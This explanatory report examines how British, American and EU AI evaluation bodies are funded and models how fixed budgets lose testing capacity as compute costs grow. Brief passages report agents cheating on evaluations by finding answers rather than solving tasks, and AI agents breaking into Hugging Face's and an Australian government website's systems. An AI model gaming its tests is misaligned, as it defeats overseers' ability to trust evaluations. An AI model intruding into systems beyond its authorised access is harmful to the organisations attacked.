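# Fixed-Dollar Budgets and the Capacity to Evaluate and Oversee AI

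## How public AI evaluation is paid for

Britain, the United States and the European Union each have a public organisation that tests advanced AI systems. Their staff try to find out whether a system can help someone break into a computer network or make a chemical weapon, and whether the developer's safeguards hold up against a determined user. An evaluation body is a public organisation that does this work, whether or not it has legal powers over the developers. Most of the effort goes into frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at any given time, which only a handful of companies build.

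Public money pays for most public AI evaluation. A legislature or finance ministry sets the evaluating body's budget, often more than a year before the body spends it. The body's oversight capacity is the amount of testing, auditing and follow-up it can do with that budget in a year, to a stated standard.

### The British, American and European bodies

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It tests leading models before and after release, researches safeguards, and briefs officials on its findings. It has no direct regulatory powers, as Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out, so it depends on developers' cooperation and its good standing with the rest of the British government.

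Its American counterpart is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the measurement agency of the Department of Commerce. The center began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. It was renamed again in autumn 2026, and NIST's official page is now titled *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The change followed an executive order that told federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence"; for now the two terms mean the same thing in law, according to Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026). Most documents about the center's money use the older name, CAISI.

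CAISI leads the government's unclassified evaluations of cyber, biological and chemical risks, and it also assesses foreign models. Its agreements with developers are voluntary, and as of May 2026 no statute gave it permanent standing. As a result, Transformer wrote, nobody in the federal government or at the AI companies has a legal duty to listen to it. Its place in the Commerce Department also looks a little unsettled, since CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report in October 2026 that three senior CAISI officials would soon answer to White House staff.

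The EU AI Office is a regulator as well as a tester. It is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, and enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Its enforcement powers over those models took effect on 2 August 2026 and, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, include binding demands for documents, evaluations of the models, orders to correct faults, and fines of up to €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover. Testing is only part of the office's work. Its AI Safety unit is one of six on the organisation chart in the European Commission's *European AI Office*, and other units promote robotics research, industrial adoption and AI in medicine.

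### What an evaluation body does with a model

Evaluators first need access to the model. Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, for anyone to download. Most of the leading American companies keep theirs private, so an outside tester needs either their consent or a legal power. CAISI relies on consent. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes new agreements that CAISI announced with three developers in May 2026. They allow government staff to examine a model before and after its public release, in classified settings if necessary.

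Developers often give CAISI a version of a model with the safeguards reduced or removed. If a model refuses every question about nerve agents, the tester learns that the refusals work but not what the model could do without them. Both matter, because a user may later find a way past the refusals.

The next step is to decide what to measure. *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026) summarises draft guidance on this that CAISI published early in 2026. CAISI wants evaluators to write down which capability they want to measure and how the result will be used before they choose tests, run them, and analyse and report the scores. The guidance covers automated benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks that a computer can mark. CAISI recommends them where tasks are structured, checkable and stable over time, and warns that they work less well where judgement is subjective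 or a person works alongside the model.

Sometimes no suitable test exists and someone has to build one. DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that the company Scale AI developed with CAISI, illustrates the labour involved. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that experts put the questions together and evaluators with doctoral-level training reviewed them. The questions are deliberately ambiguous, describing procedures that might make either a useful material or a harmful one. Scale then tested about 30 frontier models. The best got roughly two-thirds of the answers right, and models usually answered even when they had recognised a question as potentially dangerous.

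Scale keeps the test data private because a model trained on the questions can score well without having the skill. For the same reason, a public body cannot simply reuse well-known tests, and a private set loses its value if it leaks.

Running a question set is fairly simple because software sends the questions and marks the replies. Testing agents takes more work. An agent is an AI system that uses tools and takes many steps to complete a task, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a practice network. Each attempt at a task is called an agent run, and evaluators repeat runs because the same system may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. Every run uses inference compute, which is the computing a model needs to answer or act, as opposed to the computing used to train it.

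Other questions need human volunteers. "Uplift" is the help a model gives someone beyond what they already know, and the direct way to measure it is to compare people who have the model with people who do not. CAISI was still working out how to do this well at the end of 2026. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) is a request for public comment on a draft.

Afterwards, someone has to check that the scores are valid. An agent may have passed by finding the answer somewhere instead of solving the task, a problem common enough that CAISI has published a research post on cheating in agent evaluations. The evaluators then report to the developer, who may fix the problems they found, and to other parts of government. CAISI shares its findings within government partly through a task force of national-security specialists from several agencies.

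A count of published reports is a poor measure of how much testing a body has done, because publishing the results is a separate decision. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models the public had never seen. Transformer reported that the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments in June 2026, yet NIST lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in the middle of that month.

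### Testing a model and auditing a company

Testing a model means giving it tasks and observing what it does. An audit of a company's practices relies on documents and staff interviews, and may not involve prompting the model. Auditors check whether the company assessed the risks it promised to assess, who can access the model's weights, and how it monitors for misuse after release.

Article 91 of the AI Act lets the European Commission require a developer to produce documentation that shows compliance. Article 92 lets it evaluate the model itself, either to check compliance or to investigate a systemic risk. For these evaluations, the Commission can appoint independent experts and request access through an application programming interface (which other software uses to send inputs to the model) or through other technical means, including source code.

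The AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information in late August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq gives 29 August. One group of requests covered safety and security, the use of independent outside evaluators, and monitoring after release. If the replies are inadequate, the office can then test the model.

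Audits of a company and tests of its models cannot replace each other. A company may follow all its written procedures and still release a model with a dangerous skill that the procedures never covered, and a model may pass every test even though its company guards the weights poorly. An audit budget mostly pays for the time of lawyers and specialists, while a testing budget has to cover computing and access as well as staff.

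### How the money arrives

The United States funds public AI evaluation through appropriations, which are a legislature's grants of a stated sum to a body for a stated period. *Overview of FY2027 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) describes the yearly act through which Congress funds NIST, along with the Justice Department and NASA. The federal fiscal year runs from October through September and is named for the year in which it ends.

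NIST starts preparing a budget request more than a year before it can spend the money. According to *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026), in June 2026 NIST was spending its fiscal 2026 money, Congress was debating the fiscal 2027 budget, and work had begun on the fiscal 2028 request. That request goes to the Commerce Department, then to the White House budget office, and then to Congress. The money will pay for testing between October 2027 and September 2028, very likely on models that nobody had built when NIST started on the figures.

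A larger budget for NIST does not necessarily mean more money for the evaluators at CAISI, which is a small part of NIST's laboratory programmes. For fiscal 2027, the House's draft gave NIST as a whole about 50% more than the administration had requested, but the extra money was for a manufacturing programme and for projects that members of Congress had chosen. The laboratory programmes got slightly less than requested. After the president signs the appropriations act, the executive branch still reviews NIST's plan for spending the money.

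Press reports often confuse authorizations with appropriations, which are a different kind of law. An authorization permits a level of spending but provides no money until an appropriation follows. A draft bill that Transformer discusses would authorize $100 million for CAISI, about ten times the center's appropriation for the year, but passing it would not by itself give CAISI any more to spend. The sponsors of a second bill could not authorize that much because a procedural rule held them to a ceiling set by the House Committee on Appropriations.

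Congress often fails to finish its appropriations by 1 October. It then usually passes a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that keeps agencies running, normally at last year's rate, and generally bars them from starting new projects. If it doesn't pass one in time, much of the government shuts down. There was both a shutdown and a continuing resolution before the president signed the fiscal 2026 act on 23 January 2026, nearly four months into the fiscal year. A continuing resolution is harder on an office whose work is growing than on one whose work is steady, because the growing office has to meet this year's demand with last year's money and cannot be sure when the new money will come or how much it will be.

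Britain plans its spending further ahead. In a spending review, the Treasury gives each department a budget covering several years, and the department divides it among the bodies it runs. Parliament still votes the money annually, but departments know roughly what to expect; the June 2025 review set day-to-day budgets through 2028–29. These budgets are fixed in cash terms, so if prices rise faster than the Treasury forecast, the department has to cover the difference or ask for more. The AI Security Institute (AISI) also states its funding in cash terms, as £66 million per financial year. In addition, it has priority access to public supercomputers, a valuable non-cash resource for testing AI. Ministers can add to a budget partway through the period, as they did for AISI with a further £120 million in the October 2026 Budget, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to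 guard against AI risks*.

The EU sets spending ceilings for seven years at a time, currently 2021 to 2027, and raises them by a fixed 2% a year regardless of inflation. Within those ceilings, the European Parliament and the member states agree a budget every year. If they are late, the Commission may spend up to a twelfth of the previous year's budget each month, much like under a continuing resolution. The European Commission (2024) founded the AI Office inside its directorate-general for communications networks, content and technology, under that directorate's yearly management plan, so the office has to compete with the directorate's other work for people and money.

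Public AI evaluation bodies rely mainly on fixed sums that others set in advance, while regulators in some other industries collect fees or levies from the firms they oversee.

### Nominal and real terms

Such sums are almost always in nominal terms, which means money in the currency of the day, with no correction for rising prices. "Cash terms" is the British phrase for the same thing. Real terms correct for a general price index. To convert, divide the nominal sum by the rise in prices since the starting date:

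$$\text{real value} = \frac{\text{nominal sum}}{(1 + \text{inflation rate})^{\text{years}}}$$

A flat budget loses purchasing power as prices rise, even if nobody votes to cut it. If a body's budget stays at $10 million a year for three years while prices rise by 3% annually, it ends up buying what $10 million ÷ 1.03³, or about $9.2 million, would have bought at the start, a loss of about 8%. A budget that grows more slowly than prices also shrinks in real terms. The fiscal 2026 act that funds NIST, for example, raised total spending on the departments and agencies it covers by 0.2% over the year before, which is below any ordinary rate of inflation.

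A general price index tracks a broad basket of goods and services. An evaluation body mostly buys computing and the time of people whom AI companies would also like to hire, and those prices can change quite differently from the index. The amount of work also changes with every new model and every new danger that someone wants checked, and adjusting a fixed budget for inflation doesn't account for that.

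## What has happened to the evaluation bodies' budgets

In October 2025 the British government planned to give the AI Security Institute (AISI) less money in every year to 2030 than it was getting then. A year later ministers added £120 million. Congress has given the American center, CAISI, about $10 million a year for three years. The White House and senior members of both parties want it to have more, but by early December 2026 Congress had not enacted an increase.

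### Britain's flat plan and the 2026 top-up

AISI's parent department, DSIT, published its research budgets up to 2029/30 on 30 October 2025. It gave AISI £66 million for 2025/26 and £60 million for each of the next four years, a sum meant "to maintain current operations" (DSIT, 2025). AISI quotes its funding as £66 million a year, but that figure matches only the 2025/26 budget.

The cut from £66 million to £60 million is 9% in cash, and inflation will reduce the budget's value further. If prices rise by 2% a year, the £60 million for 2029/30 will buy what about £56.5 million (£60 million ÷ 1.02³) buys in 2026/27, a loss of about 6% over three years in which the cash budget stays the same. The loss since 2025/26, including the cash cut, is 16%. AISI would have needed about £277 million over the four years to keep its 2025/26 purchasing power, but its planned budget was £240 million.

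AISI's cash budget falls even though DSIT's total research budget grows in real terms over the period. Of the nine organisations and programmes in DSIT's plan, the only other one that ends with less cash than it started with is Britain's contribution to EU research programmes, which falls largely because a temporary guarantee scheme is winding down. The National Measurement System, which pays for measurement science like NIST's in America, rises from £130 million to £145 million, and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which funds high-risk research, rises from £184 million to £400 million. However, DSIT described all its figures as a guide and kept the freedom to move money between years and programmes.

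The plan lasted a year, until the Treasury announced an "additional £120 million investment" in AISI on 24 October 2026, four days before the Budget. The money is for testing new systems and developing technical standards. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) does not specify how many years it must last, although it promises the new AI Economics Institute £23 million "over the next three years" and a programme on jobs £10 million per year.

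AISI's annual budget depends heavily on how many years the £120 million covers. If the money comes in equal parts over the three financial years from 2027/28, the budget rises from £60 million to £100 million a year. Over two years, it would rise to £120 million a year, then fall back to £60 million in 2029/30. On any of these readings, the extra money is much more than inflation would have taken, so AISI's real budget is growing for now. Whether it can use the money to hire permanent staff depends on what happens when the £120 million runs out.

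### Three figures for CAISI's current budget

People who write about CAISI put its present funding at $10 million, $11 million or $15 million. They are counting different money.

Congress's funding agreement for fiscal 2026 gave NIST $55 million for AI research, including "up to $10 million" for CAISI, according to MeriTalk's *Congress Unveils $180B ‘Minibus’ Funding Deal*. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that the center received the same amount in each of the two previous years. At 3% inflation, $10 million in the third year buys about 6% less than it did in the first.

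The $11 million figure comes from NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission*, where the agency lists it as CAISI's "existing base" without explaining the extra million. NIST also counts $56 million for AI as a whole in fiscal 2026, compared with $55 million in the congressional agreement, so the same million may account for both gaps.

The $15 million figure comes from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank that wants CAISI to grow. IFP adds the $10 million appropriation to half of a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which CAISI received for use across fiscal 2025 and 2026. The loan was for building evaluation tools and finding good practice for federal agencies that adopt AI. This is narrower than CAISI's present job, but IFP counts the loan because the work overlaps.

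For fiscal 2026, $15 million is probably the best estimate of what CAISI could spend, but $10 million is the best guide to what it can count on, because the loan covered only two years. If CAISI gets the same appropriation in fiscal 2027 and nothing replaces the loan, it will have about a third less to spend than the year before.

### The request for fiscal 2027

The administration's request would raise CAISI's budget by $16 million, from a base of $11 million to $27 million. Of the increase, $11 million would pay for rapid testing of American and foreign systems, and $5 million for research and published evaluations of frontier models. NIST planned 34 new posts, with pay and benefits taking about a third of the increase in the first year.

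In a June 2026 presentation, Gates and Szakal of NIST's budget office gave a slightly different total, with CAISI's budget rising from $11 million to $28 million. The difference seems to be a $0.9 million inflation adjustment that NIST made to its whole AI programme, which the written request leaves out of CAISI's increase and the presentation appears to include.

CAISI's increase was the only one in the document. The administration wanted to cut NIST's total budget from $1.85 billion to $854 million, partly by removing projects that members of Congress had added. It wanted to cut quantum science by 32% and biotechnology by 35%.

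NIST also had to tell Congress what the money would buy. It promised eight published reports on frontier models in fiscal 2027 with the increase and four without it, rising to twelve and five by 2029. Dividing $16 million by the four extra reports gives $4 million each, but that overstates the cost because CAISI does much of its testing for the government and never publishes it. More surprisingly, NIST expected CAISI to publish slightly more reports over time even with an almost unchanged budget, and it gave no reason. Perhaps its managers thought staff would get faster with practice. The forecast is too optimistic if the cost of testing each model rises.

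Congress has not settled the matter. The House Appropriations Committee approved its bill for NIST and related agencies in May on a party-line vote, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *House Appropriators Reject Deep Cuts to NASA in FY2027*. According to Gates and Szakal, the House version would give NIST's laboratory programmes, which include CAISI, $725 million, 14% less than in fiscal 2026. An increase for CAISI on that scale would then have to come out of a smaller laboratory budget.

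The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its own text on 12 November, six weeks into the fiscal year. The majority's summary, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, lists $1.1 billion for NIST and no separate figure for CAISI. Any amount in the Senate text would be provisional, since the committee marked the bill as a draft for its own use before members voted on changes.

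As of 30 November, none of the twelve annual spending bills for fiscal 2027 had become law, and the Senate had not passed any (IBTimes UK, *Congress Faces Dec 11 Shutdown Deadline With Iran War Funding Limits Still in Dispute*). A stopgap that the president signed on 2 September keeps agencies open until 11 December, largely at the previous year's funding levels. In *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*, Trapnell (2026) quoted a Republican on the Senate's appropriations committee who expected another stopgap "until sometime in February or March".

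The White House wants the next stopgap to run to 31 March and has sent Congress a list of "anomalies", which are exceptions for programmes that need more than last year's funding. The law firm Akin's *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026) describes anomalies that include $2 billion for NASA's Moon programme, $5 billion for missile defence and more than $20 billion for submarines, but none for CAISI. At last year's rate, CAISI would have about $5 million for the six months from October to March, compared with about $13.5 million at the requested rate. If Congress then granted the full increase, CAISI would have six months left to hire the 34 people and place the contracts.

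### Proposals for $20 million, $84 million and $100 million

A House bill, H.R. 9363, would give CAISI a permanent basis in law and authorize $20 million a year from fiscal 2027 through 2032. The House science committee approved it unanimously on 25 June 2026. Its sponsor, the California Republican Jay Obernolte, called the amount "insufficient" and offered, but then withdrew, an amendment to raise it to $100 million. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that he conceded nobody could yet know how much CAISI needed and hoped to have a better idea by the time the bill reached the full House. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, also favoured a higher figure but did not want the argument to endanger the bill.

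The bill would authorize a flat $20 million a year for six years, which is less than the administration requested. At 2% inflation, the last year's $20 million would buy about 9% less than the first year's. Congress would still have to appropriate the money.

The most detailed published estimate, from IFP, is that CAISI needs $84 million a year. IFP estimated the staff required for each group of tasks that the Trump administration's AI Action Plan and the Commerce Secretary had given the center. It based these staffing estimates on conversations with members of leading evaluation organisations and on staffing in bodies such as AISI. It assumed that each technical employee would cost about $350,000 a year, which is a salary of $195,200, near the top of the normal federal scale, multiplied by 1.8 to cover benefits and running costs.

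The largest item is $24.6 million for building tests and standards. Another $13.7 million is for monitoring the field and running the tests, $10.2 million is for working with industry and foreign standards bodies, and $3.5 million is for bringing outside expertise into government. These total $52 million, enough for roughly 150 people. IFP then added leaders and support staff, plus 10% of salaries for overhead. Finally, it added 10% of the resulting base for contracts and 8% for computing.

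IFP set the computing budget as a fraction of the payroll. Working back from the $84 million total puts it at a little under $6 million. This formula leaves out the number of models, the number of agent runs per test and the price of a run, so it would give the same answer if each run became twice as expensive. IFP also assumed that a set of tests could run for many years before it needed major changes, which would free the engineers who built it for other work. If new models outgrow the tests sooner, the center will need those engineers for longer.

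The estimate is useful for pricing a list of tasks, but it is imprecise. IFP calls $84 million the minimum CAISI would need in one passage and the maximum in another. It also estimated that a minimal center, able to run basic evaluations for the most serious risks and do little else, would cost $26 million, almost exactly what the administration requested.

IFP's comparison with Britain is weaker. IFP calculated that the United States would have to spend $850 million a year on AI evaluation to match Britain's spending as a share of its government budget. But testing a given model costs about the same whichever government does it, so a country with a larger budget doesn't need a proportionally larger testing body.

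| Body and period | Amount | Status in early December 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, 2025/26 | £66m | Planned budget for a completed year | DSIT |
| AISI, 2026/27 to 2029/30 | £60m a year | Plan of October 2025 | DSIT |
| AISI, addition of October 2026 | £120m, number of years not stated | Announced for the Budget | HM Treasury |
| CAISI, fiscal 2024 and 2025 | $10m a year | Received | FedScoop |
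| CAISI, fiscal 2026 | Up to $10m | Appropriated | MeriTalk |
| CAISI, fiscal 2025 and 2026 together | $10m loan | Time-limited | IFP |
| CAISI, fiscal 2027 | $27m (or $28m with an inflation adjustment) | Requested, not enacted | NIST; Gates and Szakal |
| CAISI, fiscal 2027 to 2032 | $20m a year | Authorization approved in committee | Roll Call |
| CAISI, amendment to the same bill | $100m a year | Withdrawn | Roll Call |
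| CAISI, estimate of need | $84m a year, or $26m for a minimal center | Think-tank estimate | IFP |

The EU AI Office is hard to compare with these two because testing is only part of its work, and even with a total for the office, it would be hard to tell how much goes to testing models. The EU's spending ceilings rise by 2% a year, which offers more protection than either AISI's plan or H.R. 9363 but does not guarantee the office anything. The Commission's ability to expand the office after 2027 will depend on the budget that the member states and the European Parliament agree on.

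### Why the sums stay the same

NIST's request shows how last year's figure becomes this year's. For each programme the agency takes the amount that Congress last enacted, adds an adjustment for inflation to get a "base", and then adds or subtracts "program changes". For AI the calculation ran as follows:

$$\$56.0\text{m} + \$0.9\text{m} + \$16.1\text{m} = \$73.0\text{m}$$

The inflation adjustment was 1.7%, the same percentage NIST used for quantum science and biotechnology, though the three programmes buy different things. Across the laboratories, the adjustment covers costs such as health insurance, pay, shared services and general price rises, with no separate item for AI computing. Any increase beyond this needs a written justification. For CAISI's increase, NIST had to list each new post, break down the spending and set targets for five years.

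A programme whose costs rise by 1.7% can therefore maintain its work without anyone having to defend it. If the cost of testing rises by 20%, CAISI has to ask for a larger budget just to continue the same work, and Congress will see the request as an expansion.

Even the small adjustment for inflation can be cancelled by a cut. For the Manufacturing USA programme, NIST added $105,000 for inflation and then proposed a $105,000 cut to offset it, leaving the request at $37 million, the same as the year before.

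The wording of the appropriation also holds down CAISI's budget. The agreement provides "up to $10 million" for CAISI out of $55 million for AI in NIST's much larger research account, so NIST could spend less than $10 million and still comply. Spending much more would be difficult because, according to MeriTalk, the fiscal 2026 bill requires agencies to get approval from Congress before moving money to create or eliminate programmes, or cutting a programme's funding by more than 5%.

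People disagree about how tight this is in practice. IFP believes that about 70% of the research account is flexible and that NIST's leaders could find much of the money for CAISI by changing their own priorities. The arithmetic supports this, since $16 million is about 2% of the laboratories' fiscal 2026 budget, well under the 5% limit if every programme gave up a little. But the managers of those programmes were already facing cuts in both the administration's request and the House bill. A transfer within NIST also would not remove the $10 million ceiling that Congress had attached to CAISI.

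IFP also suggested funding CAISI through a Commerce Department fund for one-time expenses and through payments from other agencies that want CAISI to test something. These sources might pay for a laboratory or a single project, but they are a poor way to pay salaries, because the center would have to find the money again the following year.

Authorizing laws can fix a number for even longer. If H.R. 9363 passed unchanged, it would write $20 million into law until 2032, along with a cap on the number of "critical technical experts" the center could hire. Obernolte also proposed an amendment to remove the cap, but withdrew it, again because he did not yet know the right number.

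In Britain the budget stayed flat for a simpler reason. DSIT based it on the work AISI was doing in 2025 and allocated about the same sum for each of four years. This is a sensible way to budget for an organisation whose work is steady, such as a museum. For AISI, it meant deciding in 2025 that testing the models of 2029 would take no more money than testing the current ones.

### Whether the summer's incidents moved the money

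In the United States, the proposals for more money came before July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The proposals were therefore not a response to that disclosure or to the incidents that followed.

IFP points out that officials prepared the fiscal 2027 request before the spring release of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, whose hacking abilities alarmed Washington. On 21 April a coalition of 26 organisations, including IFP and led by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), wrote to House appropriators to ask for more than $10 million for CAISI. The coalition based its case on American leadership in technology, standards and public trust (ARI, 2026). Obernolte offered his $100 million amendment in June.

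Obernolte questioned the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, at a hearing the day after OpenAI's disclosure. Kratsios agreed that CAISI "can certainly benefit from more resources". According to FedScoop, Obernolte cited the attack as proof that the center's work was urgent and estimated that it would eventually need "closer to $100 million a year", the same figure he had put forward a month earlier. The stopgap that became law six weeks after the hearing kept CAISI's funding at the old rate.

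In Britain, by contrast, the last plan published before the summer was the flat one, and the £120 million followed the incidents. In reporting the announcement, The Straits Times cited those incidents, including the discovery in September that an OpenAI model had hacked an Australian government health statistics website. It also mentioned that governments and companies had shut down websites on 22 October after AI models found critical flaws in the programming language PHP. The shutdowns came two days before the announcement, probably too late to affect it.

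The Treasury cited cyber, biological and emerging AI-enabled threats in general as the reason for the money. Ministers may have been reacting to the summer's incidents, to the stronger models released in the spring, or to both. The incidents probably helped secure the money, given the timing, but there is no published British proposal from before July, comparable to NIST's request, to check this against.

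### The case for deciding every year

Despite this record, Obernolte's reason for withdrawing his amendment is a good argument for legislatures to keep setting these budgets annually. Nobody knew in June 2026 whether CAISI needed $20 million, $84 million or $100 million, and a law that fixed its budget for a decade would probably have set the wrong amount. A committee that reviews the budget each year can raise it if it is too low or cut it if it is too high.

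Britain's experience offers some support for this. DSIT's four-year plan gave AISI a predictable budget, but the plan was out of date within a year, and ministers changed it in the annual Budget. If they had treated the plan as binding, AISI would have received only the planned £60 million.

Yearly votes also let legislators decide what the money is for. Congress used the fiscal 2026 agreement to tell NIST to evaluate American and Chinese AI capabilities. Patty Murray, the senior Democrat on the Senate's appropriations committee, argued that passing the bills would ensure that Congress decided how to spend taxpayers' money, rather than the president and his budget director. Her argument has some force for a center whose publications the White House can stop.

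Legislators also attach conditions to funding. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* requires agencies to report cost overruns of more than 10% immediately and to give their inspectors general full access to documents. Officials who must request money again the next year have a strong reason to comply, and they also have to explain money they did not use. In fiscal 2025, NIST committed only $38 million of the $51 million Congress appropriated for AI, and it carried unspent money into 2026. NIST's figures do not show how much of this, if any, was CAISI's, but a legislator could fairly ask about it before doubling the center's budget.

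The argument's weakness is that it assumes Congress makes the decision every year. Congress could have changed CAISI's $10 million for fiscal 2025 and fiscal 2026 but kept the same figure both times. It has so far put off the decision for fiscal 2027, and the stopgap has automatically carried the old figure forward without accounting for new information.

Congress can keep control of the money without making it expire every September. It votes each year on new money for NIST's research account, which pays for CAISI, yet NIST carried about $81 million of uncommitted money in that account from fiscal 2025 into 2026 and recorded none as expired. A balance like that can help the center finish tests and honour contracts when the next spending bill is late, though it does not increase the amount Congress provides each year.

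## The arithmetic of a fixed sum and rising costs

Inflation of 3% a year cuts the purchasing power of a flat budget by about 8% in three years, but the cost of the computing an evaluation body needs can rise or fall several-fold in one year. A short formula shows how much this matters.

### The formula

Suppose a body's budget exactly covers one year's programme of testing. Let $s_i$ be the share of the budget spent on input $i$, such as staff or computing, so that the shares add up to 1. Let $g_i$ be the annual growth in the cost of that input for the same programme, counting changes in both price and quantity. If an hour of computing costs the same as last year but every test needs twice as many hours, $g_i$ for computing is 100%.

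After $t$ years, input $i$ costs $s_i(1+g_i)^t$ times the original budget, and adding up the inputs gives the cost of the whole programme. With a flat budget, the share of the programme that the body can still afford is

$$C(t) = \frac{1}{\sum_i s_i(1+g_i)^t}$$

If the budget grows by a fraction $b$ each year, multiply the result by $(1+b)^t$.

When there is only one cost, or when all costs grow at the same rate, the time it takes a flat budget to lose half its capacity is

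$$t_{1/2} = \frac{\ln 2}{\ln(1+g)}$$

A fixed sum buys half as much after about 23 years if costs grow by 3% a year, after 20 months if they grow by 50% a year, and after one year if they double annually.

### A worked example

The following figures are illustrative and do not come from any body's accounts. A body spends 60% of its budget on staff, whose cost grows by 4% a year, 15% on other things that grow by 3%, and 25% on compute. Its budget is flat. If compute costs grow 1.5-fold a year, the programme's cost after three years, as a multiple of the original budget, is

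$$0.60 \times 1.04^3 + 0.15 \times 1.03^3 + 0.25 \times 1.5^3 \approx 0.67 + 0.16 + 0.84 \approx 1.68$$

The body can then afford 1 ÷ 1.68, or 59%, of the programme it began with. The table gives the results for three assumptions about compute, and the annual budget growth needed to afford the full programme in the third year.

| Compute cost for the same programme | Affordable after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | Budget growth needed |
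|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 97% | 95% | 92% | 3% a year |
| Grows 1.5-fold a year | 87% | 73% | 59% | 19% a year |
| Triples every year | 65% | 33% | 13% | 97% a year |

General inflation accounts for little of the loss in the two lower rows. If pay and other prices did not rise, the body could afford 63% of its programme instead of 59% when compute costs grow 1.5-fold, and still 13% when they triple. Raising the budget by 2% a year, as the EU does with its spending ceilings, would increase these shares only from 59% to 63% and from 13% to 14%.

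The losses also speed up, because the fastest-growing cost takes up an increasing share of the total. With 1.5-fold growth, the programme's cost rises 15% in the first year and 23% in the third, by which time compute makes up half of it.

A small compute share gives a fixed budget some protection, but not for long. The Institute for Progress estimated that CAISI needed $84 million, about 7% of it for computing. With that share, and the rest of the budget split between staff and other costs as before, CAISI could afford 78% of its programme after three years if compute costs grew 1.5-fold each year, and 34% if they tripled each year.

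The result therefore depends mostly on how fast compute costs grow "for the same programme", which has at least three reasonable meanings. The evidence suggests a different growth rate for each.

### The same tests at a fixed level of capability

An evaluation body might want to know each year how cheaply anyone can use an AI model with a given skill, such as answering most of a set of doctoral-level science questions. It would run its test on the cheapest model with that skill.

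The price of a given level of AI performance has fallen very fast. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, combined benchmark results with archived price lists from April 2024 to November 2025 and estimated that the price of a given score falls five- to tenfold a year. A September 2026 report by Luke Emberson and David Roodman, summarised in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, found a faster fall of about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year, since 2023. In one of their examples, described in Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*, an OpenAI model from January 2025 answered science questions for $0.30 each. Less than 18 months later, a newer model achieved the same score for $0.0004 a question. According to Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless*, the fall is fastest when a capability is new, at about 66% a quarter, and slows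 to 32% a quarter after two years.

In the worked example, if compute costs fell fivefold each year, the body could afford 119% of its original programme after three years. Nearly all the benefit comes in the first year, because compute started as only a quarter of the budget. Rising pay and other prices then slowly use up the saving, and in the eighth year the flat budget no longer covers the programme.

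These price studies assume a buyer who always switches to the cheapest adequate model. An evaluator who needs to retest a particular model, perhaps because someone has found a new way past its safeguards, cannot switch. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) separates the two cases using 21,024 posted prices. Developers charge by the token, a small chunk of text that a model reads or writes. From January 2025 to July 2026, the price per token at constant quality fell by about 40% a year, but the price of any given model fell by only about 7%. Almost all the improvement came from new models that offered more capability at a similar price. If the body in the example kept testing the same models, it could afford 96% of its programme after three years.

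The evidence for falling costs is also weakest for agents, which are among the most demanding systems to test. Emberson and Roodman used benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. Gundlach and colleagues included SWE-bench Verified, in which agents fix bugs in real software, and their central estimate was that costs fell 4.7-fold a year. But they had only 13 data points, and the 90% confidence interval runs from a 32-fold fall to a rise of almost 50%. Zhu found no clear fall in the quality-adjusted price of a completed task, although that part of the study relied on token counts from a single measurement in mid-2026.

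### The same tests on each year's newest model

A body that tests new releases has to pay for however much computing the new model uses. If the price per token grows at rate $p$ and the number of tokens per test at rate $q$, compute costs grow by

$$1+g = (1+p)(1+q)$$

A test can become more expensive even when the price per token falls. Gundlach and colleagues give a hypothetical case in which the price of inference falls tenfold but a slightly better score requires a hundred times as much inference, so the test costs ten times as much. In practice, the price per token of the models on sale has barely changed. Zhu found that the average posted price rose by about 7% a year, because new models tend to cost about as much per token as the ones they surpass. Most of the growth in the cost of testing must therefore come from an increase in the number of tokens used per test.

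Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the cost of running the record-holding model on a benchmark rose three- to eighteenfold a year. Even the low end of that range matches the tripling case in the worked example. But few models set a record, and the paper's frontier samples contain only five to seven models per benchmark. The researchers also found that the average cost of running SWE-bench Verified, across all the models with data, stayed roughly flat. The study can therefore support either the 92% or the 13% result, depending on whether the body tests typical models or the most capable ones, which most evaluation bodies care more about.

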